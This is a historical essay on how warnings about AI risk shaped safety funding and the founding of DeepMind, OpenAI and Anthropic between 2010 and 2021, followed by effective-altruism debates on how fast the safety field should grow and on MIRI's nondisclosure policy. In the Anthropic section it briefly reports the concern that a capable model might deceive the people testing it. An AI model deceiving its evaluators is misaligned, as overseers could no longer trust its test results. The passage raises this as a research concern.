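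## One warning, two results: research grants and new AI companies, 2010 to 2021

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at nearly all mental work. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had argued publicly with Yudkowsky about the danger of such a machine, and the company met its first major investor through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Over the next few years, warnings about this danger brought in millions of dollars for safety research. They also helped start two more AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

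### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Legg was worried about AI before DeepMind existed. The institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and on Halloween 2009 he spoke on the subject to about 50 people in London. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the talk ended with a slide on the "Halloween Scenario", Legg's vision of the early 2020s. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, after DeepMind had started, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

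Legg disagreed with the institute about the remedy. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post giving his impression that the institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. Legg compared this to betting on a single horse, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several teams and dropping any that made no progress. Ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team was making clear progress, and then the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

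Legg understood the warning but drew a different conclusion from it. He planned to leave most of the safety work until a team was making serious progress, which Yudkowsky considered too late.

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game designer and a neuroscientist, and wanted AGI mainly as a way to do science. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how the two men went to America to raise money. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel invested in 2010. Yudkowsky's institute ran the Summit partly to find donors for its own work, but in this case it helped DeepMind find an investor, even though DeepMind planned to build the AGI that the institute feared.

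The introduction may have mattered less than the story suggests, because Thiel liked contrarian investments and might have heard of DeepMind some other way. Yudkowsky also didn't give Hassabis the idea. *Book review* on LessWrong, a second review of Mallaby's book, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared that crowd's assumption that AI would be safest if a single elite team built it, and he sometimes imagined the team in a secluded research centre like the Manhattan Project's.

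Other people who feared AI invested in DeepMind. Tallinn's investment fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, bought a small stake and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI. He boasted about the investment to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and both reviews say this brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Musk tried to buy the company himself but failed. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and he bargained for a committee to oversee the technology's safety and ethics. The committee has since disappeared, and the Millicosm review calls the plan a complete failure.

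### A book, an open letter and 37 grants

The campaign for safety research reached a much larger public in 2014. On 1 May the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to argue that people shouldn't dismiss the subject as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profits was doing serious research on the subject, and compared this to receiving a message from aliens who would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we would leave the lights on.

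Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them, but put off working out how to tame it until they have found an egg. Most of the book develops the arguments of his earlier papers in much more detail. The book is difficult, but it became a bestseller. Musk recommended it to his followers in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared building AI to summoning a demon.

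Musk had learned about the danger from conversation as well as from the book. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 blog post, quotes a magazine account of an earlier conversation between Musk and Hassabis at Musk's rocket factory. Musk reportedly said a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on them, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there.

Talk of a demon suited newspapers, which often illustrated these warnings with pictures of the Terminator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had started in 2014, tried a quieter approach by holding a conference without reporters in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guests included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell, Steinhardt and Christiano, along with Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural network researcher at Google.

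The open letter that followed was mild. It said that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and recommended research on making it "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It didn't mention extinction, and a reader could agree with every sentence without believing in superintelligence. Thousands of people signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. A few years earlier, LessWrong participants had hesitated over a petition because headlines might draw in the general public. The letter did make headlines, but it also let established researchers say in public that safety was part of their job.

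Musk said he donated because of the signatures. On 15 January he promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy later added about $1.2 million. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each, and kept about $4 million for a later round.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy led by Bostrom. MIRI received $250,000. Other winners studied how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, how a system could explain its decisions, how AI would affect the economy and how soldiers could keep control of autonomous weapons. When he announced the grants, Tegmark said that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues.

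This is fairly good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument for publicity. Once money was available, able people applied for it in greater numbers than the Singularity Institute had ever attracted. However, academics apply for most grants they can plausibly fit, and "robust and beneficial" was broad enough to fit easily. The evidence for the fourth and fifth steps is weaker. Research on the economy or on weapons may be valuable, but few of the 37 projects addressed the paperclip case directly.

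Funders then backed permanent institutions. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who had advised donors against the Singularity Institute in 2012, was now directing much of this money. GiveWell had started cautiously with *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a "shallow overview" of a subject it had not examined before.

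People who built AI still differed on whether to take the risk seriously. In the comments on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one participant wrote that most machine-learning researchers thought people who worried about superintelligence were uneducated cranks. Another, who had worked at a machine-learning startup, said colleagues there had debated the issue over lunch and expected it to matter eventually, but couldn't imagine how the systems they struggled with every day would become dangerous.

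### OpenAI

Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, repeated the warning about unfriendly AI almost unchanged in two blog posts in early 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, explained that the danger lay in indifference, not malice, and recommended Bostrom's book. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei, all three of whom had taken part in the 2013 conversation about how to present the problem.

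Altman then decided to build AI. Musk's later lawsuit against him made many of the founders' e-mails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could "stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed better to him for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit.

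A month later he had a plan that included safety. Seven to ten researchers would start work, and a board of five, perhaps including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. The researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to cut corners. By November he also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

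Musk gave another reason at the trial in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* noted that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

Fear of AI had persuaded the founders, but they hoped to recruit researchers with the mission and the company of excellent colleagues. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he and Altman exchanged drafts of its opening. Both drafts promised work for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make money, and neither mentioned the risk that an AI might have the wrong goals. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that competition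 from DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if DeepMind won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news.

In the e-mails, the OpenAI founders kept returning to the question of who would own the AI, whereas the main danger in Bostrom's book is that nobody knows how to give a machine good goals. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that many AIs of about the same ability could "keep any one bad actor in check". That may help if the AIs do what their owners want, but if none of them do, spreading the technology widely just gives more people a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation by turning the subject into a contest over who would get AI.

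OpenAI's founders knew the objection that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. In January 2016 somebody raised it with Musk in writing and enclosed a link to an essay on the subject. Sutskever, who had left Google to join OpenAI, accurately summarised the essay's argument that if AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right strategy for the moment, at least for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup". So they had chosen a policy with a known risk partly because it would attract researchers.

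OpenAI soon needed more money than a non-profit could easily raise. When it launched, Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial puts his eventual contribution at $38 million, nearly four times what he had promised for safety grants. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own figures, which are less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

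By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman and Sutskever told a colleague that they wouldn't accept any structure that gave one person absolute control of AGI, and in September they told Musk that he was asking for such control. OpenAI says that when Musk didn't get majority equity and full control, he walked away and told the others they would fail.

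At the trial, each side used the fears behind OpenAI's founding against the other. Musk accused Altman of betraying a charity. Altman testified that Musk was the one who wanted control, according to DW (2026). Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reported that lawyers also disputed how important AI safety had been to Musk. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Because the dispute was about promises to a charity, the verdict is not evidence of how sincerely anyone feared AI.

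The 2015 e-mails are better evidence, because the founders wrote them before they had anything to sue over. But lawyers and OpenAI chose which ones to release, and a fear of Google could have suited the founders' ambitions. Altman had already studied AI and might have wanted to work on it anyway. Still, he raised the question of stopping AI in a private message, before he proposed building it, and his safeguards would have made little sense unless he thought the technology was dangerous.

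### Anthropic

Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and led much of its research on large language models. He left in December 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah and several other OpenAI colleagues. In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who about ten years earlier had found no good rebuttal to Yudkowsky's arguments. That was roughly 18 times the total the Future of Life Institute had awarded to its 37 research teams.

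There is less evidence about the motives of Anthropic's founders than about those of OpenAI's, and most of it is what they have said since. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Fortune that he and his colleagues had believed more strongly than others that models would keep improving as they grew, and that they would also need alignment work, because making a model bigger doesn't give it the right values. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025) reports a similar sequence from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that OpenAI's founders didn't trust Hassabis with AGI and that some of them then split off to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after the split, so his account is second-hand.

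Anthropic set out its argument for building AI in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Some dangers, such as a model that deceives the people testing it, may appear only in very capable systems. Researchers need such systems to study these dangers, but they are too expensive for a university or a small charity. A company can pay for them by selling products, and leading the field may also give it some influence over the field's rules and habits.

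The original case for publicity assumed that recruits would mostly choose between safety and capabilities research. But Amodei, who had been thinking about the danger since at least 2013 and had helped write the best-known list of safety problems, concluded that he had to build more powerful models to do safety research.

### The charge that publicity brought the danger closer

Altman made the best-known version of this charge in February 2023, though he meant it as a compliment. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly any respectable person would discuss the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

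The claim about DeepMind fits Mallaby's account of the meeting with Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. The 2015 messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* never mention Yudkowsky, so his influence seems to have come mostly through Bostrom's book and mutual acquaintances. Altman would know his own reasons, but he was also teasing a man who was by then one of his company's harshest critics, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of someone who never trained a large model.

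*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* had made the full argument six years earlier. Worried people tried to warn the world, and some rich people listened and gave their money to an organisation that made the problem worse. DeepMind's comfortable lead had given it time to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. OpenAI took that time away by becoming a credible competitor, and it helped to create other competitors by publishing its results.

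*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can give up speed for safety. In simplified form, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose a careful leader with c = 0.8 has one rival, which has c = 0.5 and puts nothing into safety. The leader can put almost 0.3 into safety and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If publicity then creates another careless rival with c = 0.7, the leader can put in only about 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a new company can add to the danger even if it never wins.

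Something like this happened in 2022. Anthropic had a working chatbot that summer and held it back. OpenAI then heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it and, according to the LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby, released ChatGPT rather hastily as a result. Five months later DeepMind's Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". All three companies had founders who had taken the danger seriously, but Anthropic's existence still hurried OpenAI, despite Anthropic's caution.

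The 2017 post also considered the possibility that DeepMind and OpenAI were working on nothing relevant to superintelligence, which its writer thought more likely. In that case OpenAI would still do harm by attracting money, attention and talented people that should have gone to groups such as MIRI. The writer's main example was a three-year, $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy had just made to OpenAI. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre combined. Open Philanthropy didn't think OpenAI was short of money, and hoped that Karnofsky would be a good influence.

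The prediction about relevance now looks wrong, since the kind of research OpenAI was doing led to today's most capable AI systems. The complaint about the grant is more convincing, because money meant for safety went to a company that was making AI more powerful.

One reply is that the money was coming anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin using deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Google hired all three the following year, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he thought it had become too mainstream, and Facebook later offered more for the company than Google did. All this happened before the newspaper article, the bestseller and the open letter, and none of it required anyone to worry about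 superintelligence.

The scale of spending in OpenAI's first years also supports the reply. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. OpenAI was offering new staff $175,000 and a bonus. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. If OpenAI had never existed, Google would still have had the chips and many of the same people.

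The warning may not have added much to total investment in AI, but it could have moved money and talented people towards the most general systems earlier than commerce would have. Companies could have used deep learning for years to sort photographs and place advertisements without trying to build AGI. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but the Millicosm review says such models were never as central to Google's strategy as they were to OpenAI's. DeepMind underestimated how much making models bigger would achieve, and fell behind around 2019. OpenAI's founders had talked about AGI from the start and were ready to bet on bigger models.

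Defenders of the new companies also argue that if somebody is going to build AGI, it should be somebody who knows the risk. Some evidence suggests that their concern affected what they did. TIME describes how Legg raised the risks of AGI with job applicants at DeepMind. In 2017 researchers from the rival companies OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published an early paper on training AI from human preferences. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

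Later events make those examples look less reassuring. Training on human preferences made language models safer to use and made ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted. The promise to stop competing was easy to make in 2018 because it applied only when another project was close, and OpenAI could decide which projects counted. Understanding the danger does not make people stop, either. Bostrom once asked Hinton why he did his research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

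The race model helps explain why people disagree about this reply. A newcomer with c = 0.7 adds no risk if it spends at least 0.2 on safety, since it then threatens the leader no more than the old rival did. It reduces the risk only if it wins and the winner would otherwise have been more careless. For example, if the leader at 0.8 spent nothing on safety, disaster would be certain, but a newcomer at 0.9 could spend almost 0.1 on safety and still win. OpenAI's defenders tend to imagine that AGI would otherwise have come from a company with no interest in the danger. Its critics compare it with DeepMind, which had Legg and a promised safety committee, and which existed partly because of the same publicity.

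Altman answered more boldly that acceleration could be good. He thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrives soon but improves slowly. If nobody builds it for a long time while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever finally does could run it on enormous amounts of computing power at once, and the leap would be sudden. Starting earlier would give people weaker systems to learn from. This argument is reasonable for computing power that exists anyway, but it is a weaker defence of a company that then gets other people to build far more, as the success of ChatGPT did. Starting earlier also leaves less time for safety research.

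Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, partly because of rivalry between America and China. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that China is mostly an excuse, and points out that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons. The dates support the reviewer's suspicion about China. Altman's first message to Musk names Google, and the founders' early e-mails mention DeepMind often. China comes up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that it might be another reason to change course.

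Those e-mails are good evidence of motive, but they can't show what would have happened if Altman and Musk had never heard the warning. Sutskever might have stayed at Google and built large language models there. Google might also have waited longer to release them, since it had such models before ChatGPT and rushed out its own chatbot only in the months after ChatGPT's release.

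## How fast a young field should grow, 2014 to 2021

People who wanted more safety research had far less money than Musk or Google and had to divide their time between studying the problem and recruiting others to study it. Recruiting early gives a field longer to grow, but any early mistakes also have more time to spread. Between 2014 and 2017 several people tried to work out the right balance. Most belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

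### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work against a distant danger to humanity's whole future does the most good. His main example was AI.

His reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, people's tendency to see a danger less clearly the further off it is. A researcher who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was more serious, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. This wouldn't be her fault, but someone who started later would waste less effort because they would know more.

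Ord weighed this against four reasons to start early. One is course setting, because a movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by turning sooner. Another is self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse, because people then benefit for longer. Some research also has serial depth: one stage can't begin until the previous one is complete, as with a skyscraper's storeys. Extra people can't speed this up much, so the work has to start early. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

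The remaining reason, growth, bears most directly on publicity. Recruits can find more recruits, and Ord thought a movement might grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached the people easiest to interest. He guessed that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. That is possible but would require fast growth for decades, since anything that grows 20% a year takes about 25 years to multiply a hundredfold. Ord thought most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

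He also thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He concluded that people should spend most of the next decade on growth, training and choosing a direction, and do most of the specialist research in later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or earn the field some academic respect. He also warned that growing too quickly might make good work harder to notice, change a movement's core values or make the movement more likely to collapse.

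Commenters in 2014 gave several reasons for doing research sooner. One argued that a movement needs interesting research to form around, because this draws people who care about the research instead of the people who enjoy talking, who are drawn by mere talk of it. The same commenter thought that researchers learn things from a concrete problem they could never learn by planning, and that a movement might break up before it did the work it had postponed. Another pointed out that if AI arrived in ten years instead of fifty, fewer people would have worked on safety by then, so each early researcher would matter more.

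That last objection looks stronger now. On the forecasts Ord used, specialist research could have run from about 2024 until 2040 or 2050. Organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whose median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2033. Attendees aren't a neutral sample, but if they are right, Ord's plan left about nine years for most of the research.

In January 2026 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, returned to Ord's essay with a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the decade, at the expense of research. One participant hesitated to criticise a marked success, but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and had repeatedly drained projects that were good at producing growth. Another suggested learning from the School for Moral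 Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over well-paid ones. A third said their answer depended on their view that people who expected AI very soon had too much influence on the discussion. Only three people explained their answers, and none of them tried to estimate how much the movement would have lost by doing less research.

Ord now puts more weight on uncertainty about when AI will transform the world. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when this will happen, so people should plan together for a wide range of dates. Field-building may not produce results in time if the transformation comes soon, but it could be very valuable if it comes late.

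### Publicity that puts people off

Ord's hundredfold estimate leaves out the possibility that recruiting makes enemies. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, distinguished awareness (how much people know about a movement) from inclination (how well they think of it, or would if they knew more). He used "publicity" for raising awareness, for example with a stunt that newspapers report, and "advocacy" for improving inclination, usually among fewer people.

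Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits would put its growth permanently one day ahead. Each of the 90,000 members still to come would then join a day earlier, adding about 250 years of work in total, or 25 years per extra recruit. Publicity therefore looks very worthwhile.

Publicity looks worse if it also puts people off. Cotton-Barratt imagined the same movement heading for a million members. A controversial campaign would immediately bring in 300 people, putting the movement a month ahead, but would reduce the number of people who ever join by 1%. The head start adds about 81,000 years of work, but the movement ends up 10,000 members short and loses 200,000 years of work over twenty years at full size. On these figures, the loss exceeds the gain after about eight years at full size. A movement that had to finish its work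 before then should probably accept the controversy.

A slight change in a movement's appeal can also have a large effect on its size. Cotton-Barratt imagined a billion people whose sympathy for a movement follows a bell curve. If the movement attracts only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average, it gets about 72,000 members. If the threshold falls to 3.7, it gets another 35,000.

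He admitted that his estimates for effective altruism were "basically pulled out of my head". He also assumed that members cause most of a movement's growth, and pointed out that extra recruits matter much less if something external, such as a new technology, is bringing people in. This seriously limits how well his analysis applies to AI safety, because progress in AI was drawing attention to the subject whatever its advocates did. In a 2017 foreword, he said he had left out the difficulty of coordinating a large movement. He thought the best community for some problems might be quite small and contain mainly the people best placed to contribute.

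Cotton-Barratt came to a different practical conclusion from Ord about existential risk. Charities had good evidence for some ways of helping the poor, so a lack of direct work wasn't holding back interest in global poverty, but few people could point to work that credibly reduced the danger from AI. He therefore thought that doing such work, and setting out an agenda for more, was one of the best ways to recruit. Amodei and colleagues published their five problems a year later, and the interest those problems attracted fits this view.

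### Keeping the message intact

A movement can also grow quickly among people who have misunderstood it. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, compared this to the party game in which a message changes as children whisper it down a line.

Vaughan judged a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can cover, how much detail it allows, whether the setting is one where people might change their minds, and whether the speaker can adapt the message after seeing how people respond. A political argument on Twitter fails all four tests. A long conversation does well because both people can notice and clear up misunderstandings.

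Vaughan's example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Its supporters had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis on it, covering such questions as who would take the job otherwise. They also gave interviews, and a newspaper turned the idea into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan thought better framing could help somewhat but probably couldn't solve the problem. The centre moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, local groups and conferences.

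The headlines are good evidence that newspapers simplify, but they don't show how many readers went on to learn the rest, or how many would never have heard of the idea without them. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists, broadly supports the model but argues that people misapply it. Vaughan later added that some misunderstandings do less harm than others, and that effective giving was a fairly safe idea to spread.

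AI risk is probably a less safe idea, but fidelity wouldn't have prevented the trouble described in the last section. Altman and Legg both understood the warning well and still helped start companies to build the technology. Accurate communication helps newcomers understand the problem, which is the last step of the argument for publicity, but it doesn't determine what they do about it.

A bad explanation might also cause idea inoculation, a term that came to LessWrong through a post that has since been deleted. In the comments on *Idea inoculation inferential distance*, a reader explained that people who hear a complex idea explained badly remember the bad version and later mistake the good version for it. Another had noticed students losing interest after a simplified explanation because they thought they had "got it". One reader mentioned the opposite effect, that people can come to like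 an idea just by meeting it repeatedly.

In another LessWrong discussion, a doctoral student who had come to alignment through Yudkowsky's fan fiction and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asked how to interest more people in it. A commenter warned that clumsy efforts could make the cause look like something only cranks worried about, and that this "could be extremely difficult to undo". The commenter was relieved that most people weren't trying, and preferred to leave the job to people like the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave talks in person and had institutional backing. Talking to close friends seemed safe enough to the commenter, who was less worried that prestige might attract opportunists, because the subject was still hard enough to learn to put most of them off. The student replied that too few people were doing this kind of outreach, and that it might be better for more people to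 do it fairly well than for a few to do it brilliantly.

The idea comes from social psychology. As Fransen (2023) explains, psychologists first warn people that somebody might attack one of their beliefs, then present weak arguments against it together with answers to those arguments. An AI researcher who thinks AI is safe has a similar experience when they hear a poor argument about killer robots and see what is wrong with it. A meta-analysis found that the treatment makes people harder to persuade, but that the resistance starts to decay after about two weeks. This supports the warning that weak arguments can backfire, but not the claim that the damage is hard to undo. Damage to a whole field's reputation might last longer, since colleagues can keep repeating the poor arguments to one another.

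### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI went much further. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. He called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Three years earlier, he had counted published papers among measures of success.

The policy rested partly on a theory about when ideas spread. Soares thought MIRI's real product was "deconfusion", which he described as making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, for example, he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a weaker mathematician than they were, because he could learn the coherent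 concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

Soares thought AI risk had developed in the same way. In 1998 even people who are now serious thinkers about it made confused arguments. Yudkowsky, for instance, was arguing that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would also see that it shouldn't. Soares believed that evangelism would have done little good then, because good scientists can tell when somebody's concepts don't make sense. In his account, the idea began to spread among machine-learning researchers only after its advocates had cleared up much of their own confusion, and by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading *Superintelligence*.

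Soares compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to explain it. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's ideas in a few equations that anyone with the training could use. Soares saw little point in urging people to read the notebooks when they could wait for the equations.

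This is a reasonable case for waiting, but the history is less clear than he suggests. Bostrom's book came out two years after deep learning began to transform the field, so researchers might have become more receptive because AI was working rather than because the arguments had improved. Amodei and colleagues also attracted researchers with problems such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase, before the questions that confused Soares had been answered.

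The policy was also a response to the old worry about helping capabilities research. Soares explained this worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each result. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't identify a cat in a photograph, but people needed it to invent the systems that can. Publishing discoveries of that kind could hasten dangerous AI, and Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI's would be.

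This uncertainty was affecting the research. Several MIRI researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they were avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. A LessWrong commenter on MIRI's announcement, who had been thinking about how much successful people depend on focus, found the policy sensible for that reason alone.

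Soares also wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to persuade anyone or build a field. In his view, most of the world's work on the safety of advanced AI was already outreach and field-building, and MIRI was better at research. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and convince donors. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful for somebody to try this, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

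A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors each year noted that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018. The reviewer didn't want to force researchers to reveal something dangerous to get funding. But an organisation might also keep quiet because it had nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. The reviewer suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it. Hiding the best research might also make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining.

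MIRI's research disappointed its leaders, though not for lack of money. MIRI had expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million. The main secret project was an attempt to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained in the usual way. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the staff had gone about it badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. He gave it up partly because progress was too slow for the time he thought was left.

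Secrecy left outsiders with little to learn from the failed project, and few of them had been able to point out errors along the way. The failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since most ambitious research fails and publishing might not have saved it. The project was also nearsighted, because MIRI worked on an alternative to the usual methods of machine learning while developers kept making those methods more powerful. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans and wrote up many of its views, and it later turned to addressing the public.

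### What a delay costs

These arguments for restraint have to outweigh the growth lost by waiting. Suppose a safety field has 100 people and grows 30% a year, but because of a misleading framing only half of them ever do useful work. If its leaders stopped recruiting for two years to correct the framing, they would give up growth that would have brought the field to 169 people (100 × 1.3 × 1.3).

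Without a delay, the field has about 1,379 people after ten years, of whom 689 do useful work. With a two-year delay, it has only 816. The delay leads to more people doing useful work only if more than 689 of those 816 do it. That is 84.5%, or 50% multiplied by 1.69, the ratio of the two field sizes. A three-year delay could never help, because the required share would be about 110%. A two-year delay couldn't help either if 60% of recruits already did useful work.

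This assumes that the misleading framing would otherwise last for ever. Suppose instead that the leaders keep recruiting and correct the framing after two years. Even if none of the recruits from the first two years ever improve, and only 80% of later ones do useful work, the field has about 1,052 useful people after ten years. If the leaders pause recruiting for two years before making the same correction, it has 653. When people can fix a mistake while still recruiting, pausing to fix it leaves the field much smaller.

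First impressions that can't be undone have the opposite effect, especially if there is a limit to how many people might ever join. Suppose the limit is 1,000. The field that waits reaches it two years later but is just as large from then on, so even a small increase in the share of useful recruits eventually makes up for the delay. If the bad framing has also permanently put off a fifth of possible recruits, the field that didn't wait stops at 800, with 400 doing useful work. The field that waited does better as long as more than 40% of its recruits are useful, so waiting is worthwhile even if the new framing leaves that share at half.

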